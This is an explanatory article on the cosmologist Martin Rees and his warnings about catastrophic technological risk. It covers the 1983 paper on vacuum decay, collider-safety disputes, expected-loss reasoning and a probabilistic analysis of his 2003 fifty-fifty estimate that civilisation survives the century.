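# Martin Rees and the case for taking catastrophic technological risk seriously

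## Who Martin Rees is and what his warnings are about

Martin Rees (born 1942) is a British cosmologist and astrophysicist who has argued since the early 2000s that new technology could wreck civilisation before 2100. He was Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025 and sits in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. His best-known warning is a 2003 book in which he put civilisation's chances of lasting the century at no better than even. Rees was 84 and about to travel to Greece to lecture on whether humanity can survive this century when Andriotakis interviewed him for the newspaper *Kathimerini* (*Μάρτιν Ρις*, 2026, in Greek).

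Rees is an astronomer, and most of his warnings are about biology and computing, fields in which he has done no research.

### The astrophysicist

Rees studied mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge, and finished a doctorate at the university in 1967 under Dennis Sciama, who also supervised Stephen Hawking. In *Martin Rees*, a life-story interview by Alan Macfarlane from August 2007, he attributed much of his later career to luck, because he had a good supervisor and entered a field so new that a beginner could contribute. He also said he had never been much good at long chains of deduction and preferred to look for a pattern that would explain seemingly unrelated scraps of data.

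An early case of this was the question of whether the universe had a beginning. The Cambridge astronomer Fred Hoyle favoured the steady state theory, on which the universe has always existed and looks much the same at every period. Light from far away left its source long ago, so a count of objects at different distances is also a count at different times. Rees studied quasars, the intensely bright cores of some distant galaxies, which were more common in the past than they are now. That should not happen in an unchanging universe. His work helped discredit the steady state theory, according to Sonoma State University's *Martin John Rees*, and he was also among the first to propose that enormous black holes power the quasars. Hoyle supported him throughout, and when Hoyle resigned from Cambridge in 1972, the university chose Rees to succeed him.

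In later work, Rees made the first proposal to study the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, according to the Wolf Prize in Physics citation posted by Bothwell (2024). This background is faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, and its polarisation (the direction in which the waves vibrate) holds clues to how matter first became uneven. Rees also helped start 21-centimetre cosmology, which uses radio waves from hydrogen gas to study the period before the first stars. He worked on how galaxies form, how the black holes at their centres grow, and what powers gamma-ray bursts, explosions that give out more energy in a fraction of a second than the sun will in its lifetime. The Royal Society (2023) gave him its Copley Medal, the oldest major scientific prize, and called him arguably the most distinguished theoretical astrophysicist of his generation.

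Two habits of thought from Rees's career recur in his warnings. He was used to treating violent events in space as experiments that have already happened naturally, at energies no laboratory can reach, and his 1983 paper on the safety of particle physics depends on this approach. He was also used to thinking about very long stretches of time. He told Macfarlane that the sun is less than halfway through its life, and that whatever creatures see it die will differ from us as much as we do from bacteria. On that view, a disaster this century could prevent not only a human future but also a posthuman one, in which humanity's descendants, biological or electronic, have changed too much to count as human.

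### The offices and their powers

Rees has held four public positions that sound powerful. None of them allowed him to make policy on his own.

Astronomer Royal was the grandest of Rees's titles but carried the least authority. Charles II created the post in 1675 to find a way for sailors out of sight of land to work out their longitude, and its early holders ran the observatory at Greenwich. It is now an honorary title for a prominent astronomer, who is expected to advise the monarch on astronomical matters, according to the UK government's *First woman appointed as new Astronomer Royal* (2025). The space physicist Michele Dougherty, the first woman to hold the title, succeeded Rees when he retired from the role in 2025.

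From 2004 to 2012, Rees was Master, or head, of Trinity College, one of Cambridge's largest and richest colleges. The monarch appoints the Master on the college's recommendation. The Master oversees the running of the college and chairs its two main bodies, the College Council and the Governing Body, but Trinity describes the office's executive powers as limited. Rees found the job even less executive than the equivalent post at other colleges, and thought this was because Trinity had a large and very committed body of fellows.

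From 2005 to 2010 he was also president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, a position that carried more weight. Under the statutes of the Royal Society (2025), which may differ in detail from those of Rees's time, the president normally serves five years and chairs the Council, the Society's governing body of 20 to 24 people. The Council decides by simple majority, with a casting vote for whoever chairs the meeting, and must approve any policy document before it is issued in the Society's name. A president can therefore steer what the Society discusses and speak in public with its prestige behind him, but he cannot commit it to his own view about the end of civilisation without the Council's approval. Rees told Macfarlane that the Society was advising on a widening range of policy, including pandemics and climate change, and that it joined other countries' academies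 in statements timed for the summits of the G8, a group of large economies.

The peerage is the only one of the four that gives Rees a vote on legislation. He entered the House of Lords on 18 October 2005, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Rees of Ludlow*. He is a life peer, so his seat will not pass to an heir, and a crossbencher, meaning he belongs to no political party. Crossbenchers have no whips, the party managers who press members to vote a certain way. UK Parliament's *Lords membership* lists 156 crossbenchers among 775 eligible members in June 2026.

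Members of the House of Lords revise bills, question ministers and investigate subjects through select committees, groups of members who take evidence and report. The House cannot permanently block most laws. According to the Institute for Government, an Act of 1911 replaced the Lords' veto with a power to delay bills, and an Act of 1949 cut the delay to one year in most cases. Select committees have even less formal power, since they only make recommendations to the government. Even so, Rees's committee work is the part of his role in Parliament most directly related to his warnings. UK Parliament's *Lord Rees of Ludlow* lists, among other memberships, two spells on the Science and Technology Committee (2010 to 2015 and 2022 to 2025) and one on the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee (October 2020 to November 2021).

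The 1983 paper came before Rees held any of the four positions. He was Astronomer Royal when the 2003 book appeared, and the Mastership, the presidency and the peerage followed within two years. Those three offices may have affected his later warnings, but they cannot explain why he began making them.

### The terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One example is the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone. A *global catastrophe* is a disaster that does severe damage worldwide but from which humanity could recover. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed tens of millions of people, but most of the societies it struck were growing again within a few years.

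Rees uses the phrase *error and terror* for the accidental and deliberate causes of technological disaster. An example of error is a laboratory worker catching a modified virus and unknowingly carrying it home, while an example of terror is somebody deliberately releasing the same virus in an airport. For biological cases he uses the words "bioerror" and "bioterror". Both risks grow as a technique gets cheaper and easier, because more people can use it, and a larger group will contain more careless people and more malicious ones. In the 2007 interview Rees tied the danger to an interconnected world in which individuals have more power than ever before. He also worried about the combined effect of billions of people on the climate and the living world, which can do harm without anyone being careless or malicious.

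*Expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a certain kind of pandemic has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any given year and would kill 100 million people. Its expected loss is 100,000 deaths a year, although in nearly every year no one will die from it. So an unlikely disaster can deserve more money than an accident that happens every week. The estimate is only as reliable as the probability and size used to calculate it, and both may be guesses for a disaster without precedent.

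### Collapse is not extinction

Rees's 2003 estimate was about civilisation, though retellings often apply it to the human species. Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, presents it as even odds that "we'd survive the century". The British subtitle of Rees's book makes this mistake easy, because it asks whether the human race will survive.

The two claims can be very far apart. Civilisation collapses if its governments, trade, power supplies and medicine fail on a large enough scale. Billions might die and some people would still be alive. Extinction needs the last of them to die as well, including those on remote islands and in places that never depended much on the global economy. Every extinction is therefore also the end of civilisation, while a collapse may or may not lead to extinction. In symbols, with C for collapse and E for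 extinction:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C)

As a made-up example, if the chance of collapse this century were 50 per cent, and one collapse in twenty killed everybody, the chance of extinction would be 2.5 per cent. Someone who reported the 50 per cent figure as the chance of extinction would overstate it twentyfold. Critics can make the reverse mistake by showing that some disaster would leave survivors and thinking that this refutes Rees, who had claimed only that civilisation might not survive.

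There could also be an in-between case, a collapse from which survivors never rebuild. This might happen because the climate was ruined or because earlier generations had used up the fuels and ores that were easy to reach. It would count as an existential catastrophe even though humanity had not gone extinct. Whether a collapse is classed as an existential or a global catastrophe depends on the prospects of recovery, about which there is very little evidence. Societies have collapsed before, but always while others survived elsewhere.

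The distinction also affects what to do. Better laboratory security lowers the chance that a disaster starts. Stores of food and seed do little to prevent one, but they could determine whether a collapse is temporary.

### Earlier warnings

Other scientists warned before Rees that science could end civilisation. He told Macfarlane that his model was the physicists who built the atomic bomb, many of whom returned to universities after the Second World War and spent years pressing for arms control. Some of them founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and two years later it introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell signed a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from the Soviet Union and the West could meet when they had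 few other chances to do so. Rees took part in activities of this kind and knew Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the bomb and campaigned against nuclear weapons almost until his death in 2005. Rees, an admirer of these efforts, believes that the meetings helped bring about the partial test ban treaty of 1963, because those who attended reported back to their governments.

In the same interview he said that scientists have no special ethical sensitivity, and that an informed public, rather than scientists, should decide how to use science.

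The nuclear danger came from governments, since only a state could build a bomb. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described a different danger in a *Wired* magazine essay called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics could put mass destruction within reach of small groups, who would need knowledge more than rare materials or large factories. The products might also copy themselves, which a bomb cannot do. Joy concluded that humanity should give up some lines of research. Rees shared much of this view in his book three years later, above all the worry about the harm a few people could do.

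The cases that follow run from a technical question in physics to the present argument over AI:

- **1983:** a paper on whether a particle physics experiment could destroy the universe.
- **2003:** the book and its fifty-fifty estimate.
- **After 2003:** the argument for insuring against unlikely disasters.
- **2002 to 2020:** a public prediction of a biological disaster, which became a bet with the psychologist Steven Pinker.
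- **2012:** the founding of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.
- **2020 to 2021:** the House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks.
- **2003 to 2026:** the changing place of artificial intelligence in his list of dangers.

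## The 1983 paper on whether an experiment could destroy the universe

In 1983 Rees and the Dutch astrophysicist Piet Hut published a two-page paper in *Nature* called "How stable is our vacuum?" They asked whether a new particle accelerator could accidentally destroy the universe and concluded that the chance was negligible.

*A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a bibliography on the far future of the universe, lists the 1983 paper as the first to mention that an experiment might destroy the universe. Physicists had already worried about this in private. Lev Okun, who studied the cosmology of an unstable vacuum with two Moscow colleagues in 1974, recalls in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* that he reassured himself by thinking of all the collisions in the early universe. Someone he told this to was unconvinced, because nobody had ever collided two lead nuclei.

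### How a collision might destroy space

Physicists think of empty space as the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill it. But a state can have less energy than any state near it without having the least energy possible, as a ball can rest in a hollow halfway up a hill. If space is in such a state, it is a false vacuum. It is stable for now, but a lower-energy state, the true vacuum, lies beyond an energy barrier.

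The change would begin with a small bubble. Converting a sphere of space to true vacuum releases energy in proportion to the sphere's volume, while the wall around it costs energy in proportion to its area. If ε is the energy released per unit of volume and σ the cost per unit of wall, the energy of a bubble of radius r is

E(r) = 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε

Below a radius of 2σ/ε, the bubble lowers its energy by shrinking, so it vanishes, but above that radius it lowers its energy by growing and would expand at close to the speed of light. The new vacuum would change the properties of particles, so no known form of matter would survive inside the bubble.

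Quantum mechanics allows a large enough bubble to form without a trigger, but the present vacuum has lasted more than ten billion years, so this is unlikely to happen soon. Hut and Rees asked whether an accelerator might trigger such a bubble by concentrating a great deal of energy in a tiny space.

### Cosmic rays as a test already run

Nobody in 1983 had a theory good enough to calculate whether a collision could make such a bubble, so Hut and Rees looked for collisions that had already happened. Cosmic rays, which are particles and atomic nuclei that cross space at very high speed, sometimes hit things, including each other. If natural collisions more violent than any in a laboratory have happened many times without destroying space, the laboratory ones should be safe too.

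The relevant energy in a collision is the part available to make something new, which physicists call the centre-of-mass energy. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, most of its energy goes into the forward motion of the debris. For a proton of energy E striking a proton at rest, the available energy is roughly √(2Em), where m is the proton's rest energy, about 10⁹ electronvolts (eV). A cosmic ray of 10²⁰ eV, near the top of the observed range, therefore yields only about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ eV. If two such rays collide head-on, almost all their energy is available.

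Hut gives round figures for these cases in *Vacuum Stability*. When he wrote it, laboratory collisions barely exceeded 1 TeV (10¹² eV). The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), built later at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was designed to collide protons at 14 TeV.

| Collision | Available energy | Compared with the LHC |
|---|---|---|
| Older colliders | about 1 TeV | 1/14 |
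| LHC, two protons | 14 TeV | 1 |
| Cosmic ray hitting the atmosphere | up to 1 PeV (1,000 TeV) | about 70 times |
| Two cosmic rays in space | up to 100 EeV (100 million TeV) | about 7 million times |

Head-on collisions between two such energetic particles are extremely rare, but Hut and Rees estimated that about 100,000 had happened in our past light cone, the region from which light could have reached us by now. A bubble that started anywhere in that region would also have reached us, or very nearly. Hut thought that accelerators might pass 1 PeV later this century. Their collisions would then be more energetic than any in the Earth's atmosphere, but the strongest collisions in space would still be 100,000 times more energetic.

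### Heavy ions and the Brookhaven review

The argument so far covers collisions between single particles. Okun's sceptic had asked about lead, which has a heavy nucleus. When two heavy nuclei collide, hundreds of quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons, collide at once. Hut extended the analysis to heavy nuclei in a talk at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in September 1983, published the next year. He still found no reason to worry, but thought it would be useful to measure how many of the most energetic cosmic rays are heavy nuclei.

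The question became practical in 1999, when Brookhaven was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Newspapers reported fears that it could destroy the Earth, and the laboratory's director commissioned a safety review from four physicists. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000), considered three disasters: a black hole, vacuum decay, and a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

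Jaffe and colleagues updated Hut and Rees's argument about vacuum decay. If N comparable collisions have happened naturally and none has triggered a decay, the chance per collision is probably not much above 1/N, and a collider that makes n collisions runs a total risk of at most about n/N. They put N at about 10⁴⁷ for iron nuclei, which are fairly common in cosmic rays. The collider would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the bound on the total risk was 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold and similar nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron. Because both colliding nuclei have to be heavy, N falls by the square of that factor, and the bound for gold is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

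That step relies on an extrapolation, since nobody had directly measured nuclei as heavy as gold in cosmic rays at the relevant energies. The estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude and still be tiny. The LHC also collides lead nuclei, at about 30 times the energy per proton or neutron. By the reviewers' formula, this cuts the number of natural precedents by a further factor of about 100,000, leaving more than 10³⁰.

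### Kent's objection to "negligible" risks

Strangelets were harder to rule out. A dangerous one would have to be negatively charged, so that it attracted ordinary nuclei and absorbed them. Jaffe and colleagues thought this extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds. They also noted that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. But the Moon is an imperfect comparison for a collider, because a strangelet made there would be moving fast and might break up before it came to rest, while one made by two beams meeting head-on could be almost stationary.

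Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz tried to avoid this problem in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). They considered slow strangelets made in space, which would drift into newly forming stars and blow them up. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years. From this rate, they calculated that the chance of ten years of experiments at Brookhaven quickly destroying the Earth was at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. They called the collider safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

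Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, did the expected-loss sum. As Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out, the world had about six billion people, so the bound allowed an expected loss of

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 deaths

The weakest bound from the Moon, a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. A gamble with the same expected loss should be no more acceptable, and most people would think it worse, because they are averse to risk.

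De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. It would be absurd if Kent had meant that 120 people were likely to die, but he was clear that these figures are upper limits and that the true risk may well be zero. He objected that physicists had presented the limits alone as sufficient reassurance. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven group had said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, the group withdrew them and said it relied on theory instead. Kent accepted this as a scientific correction, but he was unhappy that the collider had been authorised partly because of the original version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to obtain authorisation again.

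To work out how small the risk would have to be, Kent started from British rules for nuclear waste, which treat a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing about five people as roughly the limit. Scaled up to the world's population, that gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. When he also counted future generations, assuming humanity might otherwise last a billion years, he got 10⁻²². He conceded that he had left out the benefits of the research and that some people would find his standards impossibly strict. Others had told him that a risk is tolerable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent disagreed, arguing that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one.

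The objection is a good one against the strangelet figures, but it does little to weaken Hut and Rees's argument. The Brookhaven group's updated version of that argument gives an expected loss of about 10⁻¹⁶ deaths over ten years, and the annual risk is well below even Kent's stricter limit. The argument itself could still contain a mistake, and the chance of that is surely greater than one in 10²⁶.

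The debate over whether colliders could make black holes is a reason to take that chance seriously. In 1999 physicists said that they couldn't. Two years later, as Eric Johnson recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), two teams showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could. CERN then based its safety case on the black holes evaporating, and by 2008 it had moved to a more complicated set of arguments. The LHC has found no sign of black holes. The vacuum argument is less vulnerable to this kind of reversal because it doesn't need a theory of how the disaster would happen. It assumes only that laboratory collisions have no relevant feature that natural ones lack.

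Rees returned to the Brookhaven dispute in *Our Final Hour* (2003), which contains his fifty-fifty estimate for civilisation and a chapter called "Extreme risks: a Pascalian wager". By then he was less concerned with the physics than with who should be allowed to decide. Robert Park, reviewing the book in *End of the world?* (2003), thought this was the book's most important question, though he worried that too much caution would delay science that might prevent disasters. Rees later wrote in *Existential Risks* that the media had been quite right to press physicists on the subject.

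### The problem of survivorship

Whatever the energies involved, the 1983 argument has a gap, because nobody would be around to notice if the vacuum had decayed here. Every observer lives in a region that has survived, whether decay is common or rare, so survival alone is much weaker evidence that decay is rare than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) made this objection in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* and gave an extreme example: the vacuum in a typical region of space might decay every 10,000 years, and we might just have been very lucky.

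For strangelets and black holes, we can close the gap fairly easily by looking elsewhere. The other planets and many very old stars still exist, and we would have survived to notice if some of them had been destroyed. We can't check for vacuum decay this way because the bubble travels at nearly the speed of light, so light from a distant decay would reach us at almost the same time as the bubble.

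The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom answered their own objection with the date of the Earth's formation. If decays strike a region at random, once every τ years on average, the chance that it lasts for a time t is e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, very few regions last long, so nearly all observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were below 1.1 billion years, the chance of finding ourselves on a planet that late would be less than one in a thousand. They concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. They then took the Brookhaven review to show that colliders are at least a thousand times less likely than nature to cause one, which gave a limit of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators.

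Kent was not satisfied with this either. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, a reply to their first version, he pointed out that a strangelet or an asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the risk of most disasters. He also thought the factor of a thousand was unsupported, since it was only ten on the most cautious assumptions, and he denied that 10⁻¹² was a reassuringly small risk of destroying the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him for spotting loopholes and, in the revised version, relied on the formation date only for vacuum decay. The date is relevant in that case because a bubble that swept through a region would have stopped later planets from forming.

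The figure of 10⁻¹² makes the vacuum risk look larger than necessary, because the factor of a thousand was meant to cover all three disasters. The correction for the vacuum alone is mild. One decay per billion years means about a dozen over the age of the universe, compared with about one in the original reasoning. That loosens the Brookhaven bound for gold from 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻²⁵.

The conclusion survived, but the objection exposed a fault in the reasoning. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg noted in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that Brookhaven's collider had run for five years before anyone corrected the flaw in its safety report. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) still made the old argument that cosmic rays do not produce vacuum bubbles, because the universe continues to exist, and so the LHC will not produce them either.

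### The 2025 survey of physicists

When Hut and Rees wrote, the idea that our vacuum is false was one speculation among many. Physicists now take it more seriously. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, implies that our vacuum is "metastable", meaning false but very long-lived, if the theory holds at energies far beyond any yet tested.

In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. They identified 105 suitable researchers and got 20 replies, mostly from people who had published on vacuum decay.

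The average answer to the first question was 45.6 per cent, but the answers fell into three groups. Seven people said 70 to 95 per cent, generally because they trusted the Standard Model's prediction. Seven said 10 per cent or less, many of them because they expected new physics to overturn it. The other six said 50 per cent, often to mean that they had no idea.

On the second question, 11 of the 20 answered zero. Four of those 11 reasoned much as Hut and Rees had, that if decay could be triggered, it would have happened already. Five others said 90 per cent or more, arguing that a civilisation with unlimited technology could do anything the laws of physics permit, perhaps with an accelerator as wide as the sun or with artificial black holes. The reported average of 18.8 per cent is inconsistent with these counts, because five answers of at least 90 per cent would alone bring the average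 for 20 people to at least 22.5.

The survey drew so few replies that the averages don't mean much. Some physicists refused to take part because they feared headlines about dangerous experiments, and Stone and colleagues suspected that the same fear led some respondents to give low figures. Stone and colleagues also said that the results have no bearing on existing or planned colliders. The survey does make it harder to dismiss the 1983 question by saying that our vacuum is surely stable. Confidence in the safety of present accelerators has to come mainly from the comparison with cosmic rays.

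### Where the natural record runs out

Rees has never taken that comparison to justify every experiment. In *Existential Risks* he wrote that physicists should be cautious about creating conditions "with no precedent even in the cosmos", comparing this to the care biologists should take over modified pathogens. He mentioned the accelerator scenarios again in his 2018 book *On the Future*, and Powell (2018), in *This astronomer fears a physics experiment could swallow up the entire universe*, presented him as sounding an alarm. A CERN spokesman replied that cosmic rays cause such collisions every day at higher energies. Powell did not mention that Rees had helped to introduce that argument 35 years earlier.

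None of Rees's later warnings about technology can be checked in a comparable way. Tegmark and Bostrom said that their limit does not apply to disasters that become possible only once somebody has invented the means, and gave nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology as examples. Humanity's long experience of natural viruses is a poor guide to a virus designed to spread easily and kill. There is no equivalent of 10⁴⁷ earlier collisions to count, so anyone who wants a probability has to rely much more on judgement.

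## The 2003 book and its fifty-fifty estimate

Rees's best-known judgement of this kind concerns civilisation as a whole and comes from his 2003 book. Heinemann published it in Britain that May as *Our Final Century*, and Basic Books published it in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. Rees had wanted a question mark after the British title. He recalled in *The world in 2050 and beyond* (2014) that his publisher removed it and that the American publishers then changed "Century" to "Hour" ("Americans seek instant gratification").

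The book grew out of talks Rees had given to students about arms control, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists. In an interview for Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he said he wrote it as a concerned scientist rather than an astronomer, and had tried to quote experts on subjects he didn't know.

### The threats and how Rees ranked them

Rees ranked dangers largely by whether they are getting worse. In the book, he treated asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions as a baseline, because they are as likely in any given year now as they were in the time of the Neanderthals and so can't make this century unusually dangerous.

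Rees ranked nuclear war higher. An all-out exchange became less likely when the Cold War ended, but he thought a new superpower standoff could develop later in the century. He also thought the chance of a few bombs going off in a regional war had already risen. He expected the slower dangers of climate change and species loss to get worse as a larger population used more resources.

Rees was most alarmed by biology. In *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for the *Independent*, Turney (2003) explained that engineered viruses were closer to reality than the book's other new dangers. Rees's examples included Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that searched for the Ebola virus in Africa in the 1990s without finding it. In King's (2003) retelling in *Worst possible scenarios*, such a group could by 2003 have ordered the ingredients over the internet and made the virus in a home laboratory.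 That overstated what amateurs could do at the time, although professional virologists had assembled poliovirus from mail-order DNA in 2002.

The more speculative dangers include tiny machines that copy themselves and consume all living things, superintelligent computers, and the particle accelerator accidents that Rees had examined in 1983 and still thought extremely unlikely.

Most of these could do terrible damage without ending civilisation. Rees described how it might end in an article that appeared two weeks before the book. He imagined a world in which millions of people could each set off a doomsday machine, but thought it was probably too unstable ever to come about, like a very tall house of cards. Long before that point, though, millions of people would be able to cause disasters as bad as the worst terrorist attacks. Society could survive any one of them. But people would realise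 that nobody could prevent the next, the media would amplify the fear, and society might decay until it "corrodes and regresses", even with most people still alive.

### What he recommended

Turney found the book much better on dangers than on solutions. The two solutions he noticed were narrowing the gap between rich and poor and tolerating the kind of surveillance formerly found only in police states. New York Press' *Smile!* (2014), a favourable review, also mentions arms control, better protection for Russia's ageing nuclear arsenal, and caution about carbon emissions even while climate forecasts are uncertain. According to Yetman, Rees also wanted experiments with a tiny chance of total disaster to go ahead only with public approval.

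Rees discussed whether scientists should withhold dangerous findings and whether some research in genetics and biotechnology should stop for a time, as Walker (2003) reported in *Sir Martin Rees*, a BBC profile. He was mostly against slowing science down. In a *Newsweek* interview, Braiker's *The End is Nigh — Maybe*, he said that going slow was probably neither feasible nor desirable, because nobody can foresee what a discovery will lead to. He gave the example of Ernest Rutherford, the greatest nuclear physicist of his day, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from the nucleus as moonshine. Yetman presents the book as a call for worldwide regulation of technology, but Rees told Vision that such rules would be very hard to enforce.

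That relied heavily on scientists' consciences. In an interview with La Stampa (2005), Rees said that scientists should keep track of what becomes of their discoveries, and agreed that this was about as hard as controlling a teenager. He also wanted the public to help decide which research to pursue.

These remedies don't fit the diagnosis very well. If the worst danger is a lone fanatic with a laboratory, a stronger sense of responsibility among other scientists will do little to stop him. Surveillance might, but it is also the proposal that most obviously burdens everyone else.

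### Civilisation or the species

Rees put the chance that "our present civilisation on Earth" would last out the century at "no better than fifty-fifty".

Walker opened his profile by saying that the human race had only a 50/50 chance of surviving another century, but quoted Rees correctly further down. King wrote in the *Spectator* that the odds applied to humankind. Years later, an interviewer for The Open University introduced Rees as having given the human race a 50 per cent chance. *Newsweek* also got it wrong, in the subheading to an interview in which Rees said "We won't be wiped out". The subheading, preserved in a forum post by ARTelevision (2003), *Welcome to the World's Final Century!*, warned that humankind "might not survive the next 100 years".

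The publishers had encouraged this with both the British subtitle and another, "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", which Tickell (2003) gives in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. The philosopher A. C. Grayling was more careful. In *Apocalypse Now*, he gave humankind about a 50 per cent chance of surviving, but added "at least without one or more major catastrophes".

Rees has corrected the mistake many times. In 2018 he told Undark, in *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, that it was "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out", though he thought we would be lucky to avoid major setbacks. In *Cosmic Thinker Worries about Ends of Science and Humanity*, from about the same time, the science writer John Horgan asked him whether, deep down, he thought we were doomed. "No, I don't," Rees replied. But he has not been entirely consistent. He told La Stampa that the world still had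 enough nuclear weapons to destroy the entire human species in a single event, and the book mentions a longer-term risk to humanity.

Rees's own explanations also shifted, though less obviously. In the book, the bad outcome is that civilisation doesn't survive. In *Newsweek* it became "a severe setback to civilization", and for Vision it was a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. A civilisation can survive a severe setback, as Europe did twice between 1914 and 1945, so a 50 per cent chance of one is easier to believe than a 50 per cent chance of collapse. Most of Rees's later remarks support only the milder claim.

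### Where the number came from

Rees didn't calculate the fifty-fifty estimate. Turney called it "pretty much guesswork", which seems fair, but it helps to ask what sort of guess it was.

Some probabilities can be estimated by counting past events. Rees said in 2014 that an asteroid a few kilometres across hits the Earth about once every ten million years, so the chance in a given year is about one in ten million. No such count exists for engineered pandemics or the collapse of a worldwide civilisation. The fifty-fifty figure is a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which Rees would have been willing to bet either way. We can check a weather forecaster's degrees of belief over hundreds of forecasts, by seeing whether it rains on about half the days given a 50 per cent chance, but we can't check a single forecast for 2100 this way.

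Rees seems to have based his estimate mainly on the Cold War. He told Braiker he would make a similar assessment even if he considered only the nuclear threat. John F. Kennedy had reportedly put the odds of disaster during one stage of the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and Rees thought the world had been lucky to escape.

His nuclear figures don't agree with one another, though. In 2014 he also wrote that, in any one year of the Cold War, thermonuclear destruction was about 10,000 times as likely as an asteroid impact. If he meant the large asteroids, that is

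10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/1,000 a year,

or about 4 per cent over 45 years. Kennedy's odds for one crisis were at least eight times higher. A danger of one in a thousand a year would also have to become about seven times worse to give even odds over the rest of this century.

Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of another book on catastrophic risks, has a complaint that applies to Rees as well. Its reviewer objected that the author had said what he felt inclined to say when he could have estimated each danger separately and combined them, as actuaries do. The calculation is simple if the dangers are independent, because the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each. Five dangers with a 13 per cent chance apiece would give

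0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50.

Someone could reach Rees's figure without thinking any one disaster likely. That doesn't justify the 13 per cent estimates, but a critic could at least see where to disagree.

The same calculation makes his remark to Braiker awkward. If nuclear war alone reduced the chance of survival to 50 per cent, and everything else carried a further 30 per cent risk, the chance of survival would be 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 per cent. That is consistent with "no better than" fifty-fifty, which sets only an upper limit. Rees did not say how far below it he thought the true odds might be.

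### Twenty-three years without a collapse

It is tempting to say that civilisation is still here and that Rees was therefore too gloomy. To see how much the years since 2003 can tell us, we need the annual hazard, which is the probability that the disaster happens in a given year if it has not happened already. Suppose that it is the same every year and call it h. Even odds of getting through the 97 years from 2003 to 2100 mean that

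(1 − h)⁹⁷ = 0.5, so h ≈ 0.7 per cent.

If the fifty-fifty chance of a collapse by 2100 reflects a constant annual risk, the chance of getting from 2003 to 2026 without one was 0.5^(23/97), or about 85 per cent. Rees should therefore have expected no collapse by now.

The years do count for something. Imagine someone who in 2003 thought it equally likely that Rees was right and that an optimist was right who put the century's risk at 5 per cent. On the optimist's view, the chance of reaching 2026 safely was about 99 per cent. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that Rees was right is now

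0.85 / (0.85 + 0.99) ≈ 0.46.

Twenty-three years have moved this person from 50 per cent to 46.

A constant hazard doesn't fit Rees's argument well, however, because he expected the danger to grow as more people got access to powerful technology. If N people can cause a disaster, and each has a small chance p of doing so in a given year, the annual hazard is about N × p. If p is one in 100 million, 100,000 such people would produce a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, and ten million would produce nearly 10 per cent. The table compares a constant hazard with two rising ones, all of which give even odds over the whole period.

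| Pattern | Hazard per year in 2003 | In 2026 | In 2100 | Chance of reaching 2026 | Chance of then reaching 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 85% | 59% |
| Rising steadily from zero | 0% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 96% | 52% |
| Doubling every 20 years | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 97% | 52% |

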